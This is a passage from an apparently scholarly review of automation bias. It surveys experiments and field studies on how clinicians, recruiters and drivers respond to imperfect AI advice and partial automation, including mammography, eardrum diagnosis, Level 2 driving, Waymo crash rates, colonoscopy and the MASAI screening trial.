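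In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) tested how people respond when a previously reliable aid fails without warning. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process control system. An aid gave them correct advice for several trials, then gave either no advice or a wrong diagnosis. Losing the advice made people slower and somewhat less accurate, but the wrong diagnosis reduced their accuracy much more. People who get no advice at least know they have to make the diagnosis themselves, whereas a wrong answer looks just like the correct ones before it. Wrong advice is also the more worrying failure for advisory tools, which seldom go silent and usually fail by giving plausible bad advice.

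Someone who never learns of the first failure, such as a counsellor who accepts a risk score that is too low, will be just as unprepared for the next one.

### When an aid is worse than none

Wickens and Dixon pooled earlier experiments to estimate how reliable an aid must be to help, and put the threshold at about 70%. Below it, people tended to do worse with the aid than without it. The estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so two standard errors on either side gives a range of 42% to 98%. The result supports the view that an unreliable enough aid does harm, but the threshold is too imprecise to justify approving a tool because it scores 72%.

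In the drone experiment, pilots with an unreliable aid caught fewer system failures than pilots with no aid. Each pilot faced ten failures. When busy with other tasks, pilots without an aid caught 92% of them, and pilots with a perfect aid caught them all. Two other groups had aids that their designers rated as 60% reliable. One of these aids missed three failures and gave one false alarm, and pilots using it caught 58%. The other missed only one failure but gave three false alarms, and pilots using it caught 42%.

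The pilots in that second group distrusted their alarm and were slow to act on it, which is different from complacency. They took about 16 seconds to look at the gauges after it sounded, compared with 4.5 seconds for pilots with the perfect aid, and then spent more time making sure the failure was real. The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguishes reliance, which means leaving the raw information alone while the alarm is silent, from compliance, which means acting promptly when it sounds. Missed failures weaken reliance, and false alarms weaken compliance. Too little compliance can be as harmful as too much reliance, and making people more suspicious of the tool would reduce compliance further.

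In the same experiment, the 70% rule did not hold when the pilots were not busy. Every group caught every failure, and even the two poor aids cut the average response time from about 7 seconds to a little over 3. This suggests that an aid that makes busy pilots perform worse can still help when they have time to check it. The groups were small and there were few failures, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

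People's dependence on an aid also varies with how obvious its errors are, as Wickens and Colcombe (2007) note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*. A single reliability figure does not show this or the balance between misses and false alarms. The figure also depends on what the experimenter counts. In the 1993 experiment, it was the share of real malfunctions the software handled. By that measure, the false-alarm-prone drone aid would score 90% rather than 60%.

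The suicide-risk software in the earlier example shows how much such figures can differ. It flagged 19 of 20 messages from people in danger, along with 98 harmless ones. It handled 901 of 1,000 messages correctly, so its reliability was about 90%, well above the threshold, but only 16% of its flags were right. A busy counsellor might well treat those flags as the student pilots treated their alarm.

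### More automation, and what it costs

A designer has to decide how much of the work a system does, as well as make it reliable. Researchers commonly divide that work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can do more or less of each stage. For example, it may suggest several actions, or pick one and carry it out unless the operator objects in time.

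Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) meta-analysed 18 experiments on how the degree of automation affects the people using it. As systems did more of the work, people performed better and had a lower workload while the automation functioned, but they performed worse when it failed. Their grasp of the situation also suffered. These losses were most likely when a system went from analysing information to choosing an action. Highlighting the worrying passages in a conversation is analysis, whereas recommending an ambulance is choosing an action, even though a person makes the final decision in both cases.

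The meta-analysis describes a trade-off but does not show that the losses outweigh the gains. Whether they do depends on how often the system fails and how much harm each failure does. If a system works in 99 cases out of 100, a small improvement in each of those cases can outweigh a large loss in the remaining one, unless that loss is disastrous.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) doubted that the trade-off exists outside simplified tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they studied licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and did not find the pattern expected from the meta-analysis. Such operators work in crews, know their plant well and have procedures for equipment failures, while most laboratory participants have had an hour or two of practice. Researchers can usually recruit only a few crews for studies of this kind, so they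 could miss a moderate effect. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that professionals will respond to a failing system as students do.

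## Experiments that give professionals wrong advice

The nuclear operators in the last of those laboratory studies were doing their own job, and they behaved differently from the students. Researchers have since run similar tests on doctors, radiographers and recruiters, mostly with tools that advise and leave the decision to a person. The professionals judge a set of cases whose correct answers the experimenters know, and a tool suggests an answer to each. Some of the suggestions are wrong, either because the experimenters planted the errors or because a real system made them, so researchers can measure how wrong advice affects the professionals' accuracy. Other teams have used the same design to study how antidepressants are chosen and autism is diagnosed.

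If people do well on cases with correct advice and badly on cases with wrong advice, their answers follow the tool's, but the tool may still do more good than harm. Checking this requires a comparison with unaided judgments of the same cases. Testing the transition claim also requires at least two tools of different quality, and most of the medical experiments have only one.

### A mammography tool that began with a perfect record

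Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what a patient needs next. For each image, the radiologists saw a category suggested by software that they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly. The figures for experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

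| Readers | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | about 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A reader who copied the tool's suggestion for every image in the set of 40 would have scored 70%. If the percentages in the table apply to those 40 images, the very experienced readers got about 71% right and the inexperienced about 62%, which is worse than the tool they were checking. The inexperienced readers accepted most of the tool's errors and gave a wrong rating to about a fifth of the images it had rated correctly.

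The perfect start probably made the readers more trusting than a normal introduction would have. It also recreated the situation in which laboratory participants do worst, when a tool first fails after a reliable period. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the inexperienced readers rated the tool's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two. Readers of all levels also sped up during the session, judging by the reading times in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the experiment. They may have become more practised or less careful, and reading times alone can't show which.

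The tool was also simulated, and the experimenters chose its errors. A real system may fail on different images, in ways that are easier or harder to spot. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the rate of systems in clinical use and that no patient depended on the readings. Some of these limits may exaggerate the effect, but the high error rate may understate it by putting some readers on their guard. Those readers might miss a larger share of the errors made by a tool that fails once in a hundred images.

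A more serious gap, which the researchers acknowledged, is that nobody read the mammograms without the tool. The 79.7% and 19.8% figures come from different images, so we can't tell from the fall how many of the wrong ratings the radiologists would have made anyway.

### Wrong advice compared with no advice

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of children's eardrums to 259 Swedish family doctors, trainees and medical students. Participants had 30 seconds per photograph to choose between an acute infection, fluid behind the eardrum and a normal ear. They then judged the same photographs in a new order, this time with probabilities from an invented AI that favoured the wrong diagnosis for three of the photographs.

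With the AI, participants got 83% right when its advice was right and 25% when it was wrong. This 58-point gap is about as large as the one for the less experienced radiologists. But the three photographs with wrong advice were harder to begin with. Before seeing any advice, participants got 41% right on those three and 67% on the other 18, which accounts for 26 of the 58 points. Right advice then raised accuracy by 16 points, and wrong advice lowered it by 16.

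Even the loss of 16 points needs a small correction, because people evidently change some answers on a second look whatever the advice is. Participants changed 174 of 322 initially right judgements for the worse after wrong advice, but they also abandoned about 9% of their right answers when the AI agreed with them.

In another study that Sánchez reviews, the AI left some cancers unmarked. Ten breast-screening readers in the British health service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI did not mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also looked at those cases less often and for less time. This is strong evidence of how omission errors arise, since the readers could find many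 of these cancers unaided but looked less when using the AI. However, the sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used a real AI that had done well on its developers' test images but did badly on hospital X-rays. It was right on only 12 of 21 examinations of arms and hands (57%). The 94 participants were student and qualified radiographers, who each judged up to three examinations online, many of them on a mobile phone. They were barely better than chance at deciding whether an image showed an abnormality, but the AI still improved their accuracy because its errors fell on examinations that people found easier. Working alone, participants judged 62% correctly where the AI was wrong and 49% where it was right. A weak tool can help people who make errors on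 different cases. Wickens and Dixon had estimated that an aid needs to be about 70% reliable to help, and this one was well below that.

In a computational pathology study, *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeat the task at least two weeks later with estimates from a working AI. About half of the AI's estimates were highly accurate. The specialists gave the AI's estimates almost as much weight as their own first ones (coefficients of 0.44 and 0.55). On average, their estimates moved closer to the truth. But a laboratory often needs to know only whether a sample contains at least 25% tumour cells, enough for direct DNA sequencing. On that question, the specialists followed the AI from a right answer to a wrong one 38 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 29 times.

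There were 19 of those spoiled judgements both with and without a ten-second countdown, but the countdown raised their average distance from the truth from 19 to 28 percentage points.

| Study | Tool's errors | Change with right advice | Change with wrong advice | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedman and colleagues, 259 doctors and students | 3 of 21 photographs | 67% to 83% correct | 41% to 25% correct | 64% to 75% correct |
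| Rainey and colleagues, 94 students and radiographers | 9 of 21 examinations | 49.2% to 62.6% correct | 62.3% to 57.5% correct | 52.2% to 60.6% correct |
| Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology specialists | about half of 20 images | 29 of 560 judgements corrected | 38 of 560 judgements spoiled | average error down from about 14 to 12 points |

In all three experiments, people did better overall with the tool than without it, although wrong advice did damage. Whether a tool helps on balance depends on the sizes of the gain and the loss and on how often each occurs. If right advice raises accuracy by g points, wrong advice lowers it by l points and the tool's error rate is e, then

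net change = (1 − e) × g − e × l,

which is positive as long as e is below g ÷ (g + l). For the eardrum photographs, g and l were both 16, so the tool would have helped until it was wrong half the time. For the X-rays, with a gain of 13.4 points and a loss of 4.8, the limit is about 74%.

Those limits are rough, because people would treat a tool's advice differently if it were wrong three times in four. But the formula also corrects part of the argument about complacency, because someone who accepts advice more readily loses more when it is wrong but also gains more when it is right. When people trust an autopilot more, they mostly just miss more of its failures, whereas trusting an advisory tool more also helps them correct more of their own errors.

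### Physicians with flawed advice from a language model

A language model's advice is harder to check than a category or a percentage because it comes as fluent text with reasons attached. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training protects physicians against automation bias. The 44 physicians in their randomised trial had all completed a 20-hour course in using AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult the model or ignore it. One group received the model's normal suggestions, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted a clinically significant error for three of the cases.

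Sánchez reports that the physicians whose AI advice contained errors reasoned less accurately. Both groups had the same cases, so differences in difficulty can't explain this result, though they might explain the mammogram results. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether a model that is wrong half the time is worse than none. It also included no untrained physicians, so the course may have reduced the harm considerably without preventing it.

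Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either a supposed AI or a supposed human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, which suggests that some of this deference is not specific to machines. A service that replaced its software with a second opinion from a colleague would still have part of the problem, though colleagues may make different errors and can answer questions.

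### How far expertise protects

Experts may be better at recognising bad advice. The strongest evidence for this comes from a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers each judged 20 scans with and without an AI that sometimes raised false alarms about aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel. On the scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers gave a rating of clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 with it. The count for moderately experienced readers fell from 18 to 14, and the count for very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group had only 30 readings, so one unusual reader could change these figures considerably.

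Other studies find that experience gives weaker protection. In the mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists still misrated more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. Rosbach and colleagues measured the pathology specialists' reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). Reliance averaged about 0.5 and fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under five years to over fifteen. In the X-ray experiment, students lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong and qualified radiographers lost 4.3, but Rainey and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' accuracy.

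In a study by Hedman and colleagues, the accuracy of doctors with at least 11 years' experience fell from 56% to 36% on the three photographs with wrong advice. This 20-point drop was the largest of any group. Medical students fell from 35% to 17%. The experienced doctors had more right answers to lose, but they lost about a third of them, while the students lost half, and they still finished ahead of every other group. The researchers write that their most experienced doctors were not misled by wrong suggestions, but the accuracy figures contradict this. They relied on a ratio designed to measure automation bias, which was slightly below one for these doctors.

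Expertise can protect people from wrong advice because they know enough to recognize the error, or because they pay little attention to any advice, in which case they also miss the benefit of correct advice. The experienced doctors in the eardrum experiment did not ignore the AI, since correct advice raised their accuracy by 16 points, the same as the average for all participants. Specialists in blood diseases may have been closer to ignoring advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. When the model's output was biased, the less experienced physicians lost much of that benefit.

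### Better tools, worse tools and updates

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), a working paper on recruiters, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested what happens as a tool improves, which none of these experiments shows. He started from a model much like the one in which a reviewer weighs effort against harm. He then hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés, gave a random subset of the recruiters recommendations from an AI, and randomly varied the AI's quality within that subset.

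Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. Recruiters with the worse AI spent more time on the résumés, were less likely to accept its recommended candidate automatically, and improved as they went along. The result came mainly from more experienced recruiters, the opposite of what we would expect if expertise protected against overreliance on AI.

Both groups had the same number of résumés, so lower accuracy means more errors in total. The experiment is therefore the best evidence from professionals that a better tool can let more errors through, not just make people miss a larger share of them. But it compares only two levels of tool quality on one task, so it can't show where a dangerous range begins or ends. The recruiters also had little to lose from a bad decision, since they would never work with the candidates.

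Inattention may be only part of the cause. Frequent, visible mistakes give people a chance to learn when to overrule an AI, and the recruiters with the worse AI did improve with practice. If that is why they did well, recruiters might do better still with a good AI if someone explained its weaknesses in advance, and there would be no reason to prefer a bad one.

In an earlier study, *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), 18 participants chose which targets to engage in a military simulation. They used aids that were right either 60% or 80% of the time. Some aids only organised information, and others recommended a decision. Participants decided faster with a correct aid than with no aid. When the 80% aids failed, accuracy fell more with those that recommended a decision than with those that organised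 information. At 60%, failures of both kinds of aid hurt performance.

That result supports the researchers' practical recommendation that if a tool's decisions cannot be fully reliable, it is safer to help people inspect the underlying data. It is weaker evidence that a more accurate aid is more dangerous. An aid that is right 80% of the time is wrong half as often as one that is right 60% of the time, so each of its errors would have to do more than twice the damage to cause more harm overall, and the results don't show that.

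A more accurate tool can also worsen people's performance without making them less attentive. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied people who had worked with an AI long enough to learn where it tends to fail, then replaced it with a more accurate version. When the new version made errors where the old one had been right, the person and the AI together performed worse than before the update.

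An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a tool is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its user has learned to recognise the 20 where it fails. She follows the tool in the 80 and decides the other 20 herself, getting 18 of them right, for a total of 98. A new tool is right in 85 cases. It is right in all 20 cases where the old one failed, but wrong in 15 of the 80 where she follows its advice. If she carries on as before, she gets 65 right by following the tool and 18 by herself. Her total is 83, which is 15 lower than before, even though the new tool is more accurate.

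If the new tool's 15 errors had all been among the old 20, she would still have scored 98. Bansal and colleagues call such an update compatible and measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example, compatibility is 65 out of 80, or 81%, for the harmful update and 100% for the harmless one. They found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes prediction tasks. They proposed penalising new errors more heavily during training, which gives up some accuracy to improve compatibility.

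The user in the example is not complacent. She checks the tool's output, but she chooses what to check based on the record of an earlier version. A counsellor who has learned that risk software overlooks sarcasm will read sarcastic messages closely, and may keep doing so after an update that handles sarcasm well but overlooks references to medication. She can learn the new pattern only if someone tells her or the errors are discovered. The harm from an update is therefore temporary in some jobs and lasting in others, and it can happen at any level of reliability, not only in a middle stage.

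### Rejecting good advice

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, which is evidence against the claim that partial automation is generally worse than none. But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). These losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

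The pooled result also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, combining the two tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. This weakens the usual justification for human review, because the better the AI gets, the more often a person's changes will be for the worse. It isn't evidence of complacency, though, because people who accepted every answer would do exactly as well as the AI. When a pair does worse than its AI, the person must have changed some right answers.

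In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), fifty physicians diagnosed complex written cases. Half of the physicians had access to the language model GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. Sánchez gives median scores of 76% for physicians with the model, 74% for those without it, and 92% for the model working alone. The interval for the difference between the two groups of physicians ran from −4 to 8 points, which is compatible with a modest benefit but not a large one. The physicians may have prompted the model badly, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but the trial did not test these explanations.

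Another, less critical explanation is that physicians may not know when to defer to the AI, because checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. A radiologist, by contrast, can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later randomised trial on patient care tasks found a modest improvement with GPT-4. The paper suggests that the benefits may be larger when physicians have had training in AI or work with the model in a planned way.

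*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a paper from radiology societies, calls the rejection of useful output "algorithmic aversion" and treats it as the opposite of automation bias. The same people can show both. In the eardrum experiment, the AI was right on 1,530 occasions when the participant had at first been wrong. By Hedman and colleagues' count, participants corrected their answer on 784 of these occasions and still gave a wrong one on 746. Those 746 wrong answers are more than four times the 174 right answers that participants gave up after wrong advice. The count doesn't quite agree with the accuracy figures in the same paper, since it implies that participants reached 70% overall with the AI, not the reported 75%. If the accuracy figures are correct, the ratio is nearer three to one. Either way, a general warning to distrust the AI could have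 saved at most 174 answers in that experiment, and it would have put several hundred corrections at risk.

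## Observation of automated systems in everyday use

Most people in these experiments used the tool for a few hours at most, and they knew they were being tested. A person who uses a system every day for months might become more careless or learn where it fails. Researchers who study everyday use can rarely count the errors people miss, so they rely on indirect measures, such as where drivers look, how often cars crash and how many cancers appear after a clear scan.

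### Drivers in their first month

Some cars can steer, brake and accelerate on a motorway while the driver supervises. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, on a scale from 0 (none) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). It is partial automation, like the 747's autopilot.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, worked with MIT's AgeLab to record volunteers over a month of ordinary driving. Ten of them drove a Volvo with a Level 2 system called Pilot Assist. According to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), these drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. The direction of the change is more reliable than its size, because the sample was small and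 the starting rates may have been very low.

A second study, with 29 drivers of the same model, had less uniform results. The researchers split the drivers into three groups because Volvo updated the software twice during the study. In every group, people ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist on than with it off. In two groups, these distractions increased in the second half of the month, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). The third group changed little, but its members were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. The researchers had recruited only frequent motorway drivers for that group, and they could not tell whether the software updates had made any difference.

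The 30% figure means little without a comparison. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* cites recordings of ordinary driving in which drivers were observably distracted 52% of the time, though the two figures probably count different things. Comparing the same drivers with the system on and off is more informative, but drivers choose when to switch it on, and they may choose easy stretches of road where they would have felt free to pick up a phone anyway.

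Gaze recordings from Tesla drivers show a similar change. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* uses data from 290 instances of drivers switching off Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. Drivers glanced away from the road for longer while Autopilot was on. ScienceAlert reported that most of these glances went to the large central screen, and that 22% of those lasted more than two seconds, compared with 4% in manual driving. Drivers also checked their mirrors and side windows less.

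In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, 16 Tesla owners drove on free-flowing motorways. As soon as they engaged Autopilot, they looked down and at the central screen more, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. Bainbridge expected supervisors to lose attention gradually, as people do in vigilance experiments, but this change was too quick for fatigue to explain. The owners already knew the system, and they seem to have relied on it for part of the monitoring as well as the steering.

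Drivers also learn how the car monitors them. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) followed 14 people through their first month with Autopilot. The car estimated their attention from the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a reminder, then escalated to louder alarms, and finally slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. In about 12,000 miles, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. IIHS adds that about half of these came while the driver had a hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough.

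Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64% because drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time. In the seconds around each reminder, they looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. Judged by the escalation rate alone, supervision would have seemed to improve.

Studies do not always find that attention declines. In interviews for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Tesla users described becoming complacent with standard Autopilot but not with FSD Beta, a test version of a more ambitious system. One user reported going 44 miles on standard Autopilot without looking up. The difference fits the transition claim if FSD Beta made more obvious mistakes, but drivers may also have used it on roads that demanded more attention. The same paper cites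 an on-road study by Stapel and colleagues that found no substantial difference in attention between manual and partly automated driving.

### Whether supervised driving prevents crashes

A distracted driver does no harm if the car handles whatever the driver misses. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, used insurance claims to look for an effect on safety. IIHS (2024) reports that Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles and property than Rogues without them. Adding ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, did not reduce these claims further. BMW's system brought no statistically significant further reduction either.

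Claims data can't easily show how these systems affect crash risk, because drivers use them mainly on motorways and most crashes happen elsewhere. In 2021, interstates carried 26% of US traffic but had only 10% of the crashes (Cicchino, 2024, *Convenience or safety system?*). If drivers used the system for half of their interstate miles and it doubled their risk of crashing, total crashes would rise by about 5%. If it instead halved their risk, the total would fall by 2.5%. An analyst who compared all claims could easily miss either effect.

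Cicchino counted only the kinds of crash that partial automation might prevent, and looked at motorways separately. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 26% fewer rear-end crashes per mile on motorways than Rogues with emergency braking alone, and 43% fewer on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system. The system can hardly have prevented crashes while it was off, so something else about these cars or their owners must explain at least part of the difference. Headlights may be one reason, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better of two headlight packages, and the gap in crash rates was widest in the dark.

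A much larger analysis also found no clear gain from continuous steering. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator, linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) compares rates of crashes in which a single car ran off the road. Cars with lane-keeping assistance, which steers only when the car drifts, had 5.3% fewer of these crashes than cars without lane features. Cars that could also keep themselves centred in the lane had 4.4% fewer. For crashes with at least moderate injuries, the reductions were 9.2% and 10.6% respectively. Like the insurance data, these records list the features each car was built with but do not indicate whether the driver had switched them on.

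*Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology*, by Lennox, Scully and colleagues, reaches the opposite conclusion, reporting that every published crash study of Level 2 systems in the review pointed to lower risk. Some of this evidence comes from Tesla's own figures. Cicchino cites an analysis by Goodall that adjusted those figures for Autopilot's heavier use on motorways, which are safer per mile. After the adjustment, crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported. In an early bulletin, HLDI also interpreted the Nissan claims as a sign that ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes, but the later analysis did not support this. Most of the disagreement is about what to compare. Cars with a Level 2 system do crash less than cars with no safety technology, but they usually have emergency braking too.

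Emergency braking reverses the roles, with the machine watching for the driver's mistakes. PARTS found 49% fewer rear-end crashes in cars that had it. HLDI's latest claims study, summarised in Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), found up to 39% fewer property damage claims when carmakers bundled it with several other features. We would expect this from Bainbridge's argument, since machines can watch for rare events without tiring.

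Drivers using supervised steering clearly watch the road less, yet the total number of crashes hasn't measurably risen or fallen. US investigators have blamed overreliance for individual fatal crashes, but crash rates so far don't support the claim that this kind of partial automation is worse than none. They don't rule it out either, because nobody outside the manufacturers can tell which crashes happened with the system on.

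### Google's employees and Waymo's driverless cars

Google decided against supervised motorway driving long before most of this evidence existed. In 2012 it lent self-driving test cars to employees for the motorway part of their commute. The employees had promised to pay attention the whole time and knew that cameras were recording them. By the company's own account, they came to trust the car within weeks and stopped watching properly. Google considered ways to keep them engaged, then chose to build a car that would not need a supervisor. It published no counts from the trial. Google saw distraction, as the Volvo and Tesla studies did. Its decision reflects one company's conclusion from that distraction and does not show how many crashes supervised driving would have caused.

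The project became Waymo, which now carries passengers without a driver in several US cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives an independent estimate of its crash record, although the mileage figures came from Waymo. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, the cars were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the cars had driven much less, their crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

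The hardest part of this comparison was deciding what counts as a crash. For most of the period, companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while drivers don't report about half of all crashes to the police. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Across all companies, they kept only 22% of the crashes reported with the automation engaged. They counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes, and a 68% reduction implies that human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance. Some of their judgements could be wrong, but nearly 140 more of Waymo's reported incidents would have to qualify before its advantage disappeared.

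Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. If the researchers had left out too many of Waymo's crashes, both crash rates should have looked lower by about the same amount. The difference suggests that the cars really do avoid causing this type of crash, which makes this finding less open to doubts about reporting.

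A record of 50 million miles provides almost no evidence about fatal crashes. Axios reports a 2025 US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, and at that rate human drivers would average about half a death over 50 million miles.

The gap between Waymo's 68% and the apparently negligible effect of supervised systems does not establish that the stage in between, supervised automation, is the problem. *Driving with Influence* (2026) points out that drivers use Level 2 systems mostly on motorways, while driverless cars have worked mostly on slower roads. The comparison groups also differ. Cicchino compared Rogues that had ProPILOT Assist with Rogues that had emergency braking, whereas Waymo's cars were compared with everyone on the road, including drunk and exhausted people in old cars. Waymo's advantage over a sober driver in a new car with emergency braking is probably smaller. Its record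 supports Google's judgement that a car could do without a supervisor on some roads, but does not show whether supervised cars are more dangerous than ordinary ones.

### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

Medical researchers have measured how well professionals work without the tool once they are used to it, which these driving studies did not. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Software that marks suspicious spots on the live video can raise this rate. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which it rose from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. Most of the extra adenomas in the first trial were small, and neither trial measured how many patients later developed cancer.

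Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish centres that had started using AI software to detect polyps during some colonoscopies. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this fall is about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points. If the two groups were alike, doctors working unaided were missing adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found them.

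The main objection is that the groups may have differed. Patients were not randomly assigned to the earlier or later period, so another change at the centres, such as a heavier caseload or a different mix of patients, could have lowered the rate. Doctors in the later period might also have used the software more often for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, which would have left the unaided group with easier cases but fewer adenomas.

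The aided procedures in the later period add to this doubt. Their detection rate was about 25%, also below the 28% recorded before the software arrived. If the software had helped as much as it did in the trials, the rate should have been well above 28%. The software may have helped much less in these centres, or doctors' own searching may have deteriorated enough to cancel out its help. Patients in the later period may also have had fewer adenomas to find, which would explain part of the fall without any loss of skill.

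Even if the fall is real, the doctors may not have lost skill. The study compared periods of a few months, which is a short time to lose an ability that takes years to acquire. Doctors used to seeing a box appear around a suspicious spot may instead search less actively when the software is off. This habit would harm patients just as much, but it might disappear after a week without the software, whereas lost skill would require retraining. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for some months, then test all of them unaided more than once.

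Sánchez updated his search in August 2026, but the studies behind his conclusions include no such trial. He treats the Polish result as a signal from a single study and says the evidence does not establish how large or lasting the effect is. The doctors' performance with the software also matters for patients. A lower unaided rate harms patients only when the software is unavailable or misses something the doctor would once have found.

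### Breast screening with less reading

A Swedish trial called MASAI gives the best available evidence on total harm, because its researchers followed women long enough to see many of the errors. They assigned 105,934 women in the national screening programme at random to standard reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram, or to reading with AI support. The AI rated the risk of each examination so that most needed only one radiologist, and it marked suspicious areas. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. Sánchez sets out the results:

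| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The cancers in the second row, which doctors call interval cancers, are as close as any study of a system in use comes to counting undetected errors. Some of them grew after the screening and could not have been caught, but random assignment should spread those evenly between the groups. The rate with AI was 12% lower (95% interval: 35% lower to 18% higher). The trial therefore shows that the AI did not make undetected cancers much more common, but not whether the AI made them rarer.

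The AI group also had fewer serious interval cancers, so the lower total did not hide a rise in serious cases. In the AI group, 75 interval cancers were invasive, compared with 89 in the other group, and 38 had reached at least stage T2, compared with 48. The researchers reported these counts only descriptively.

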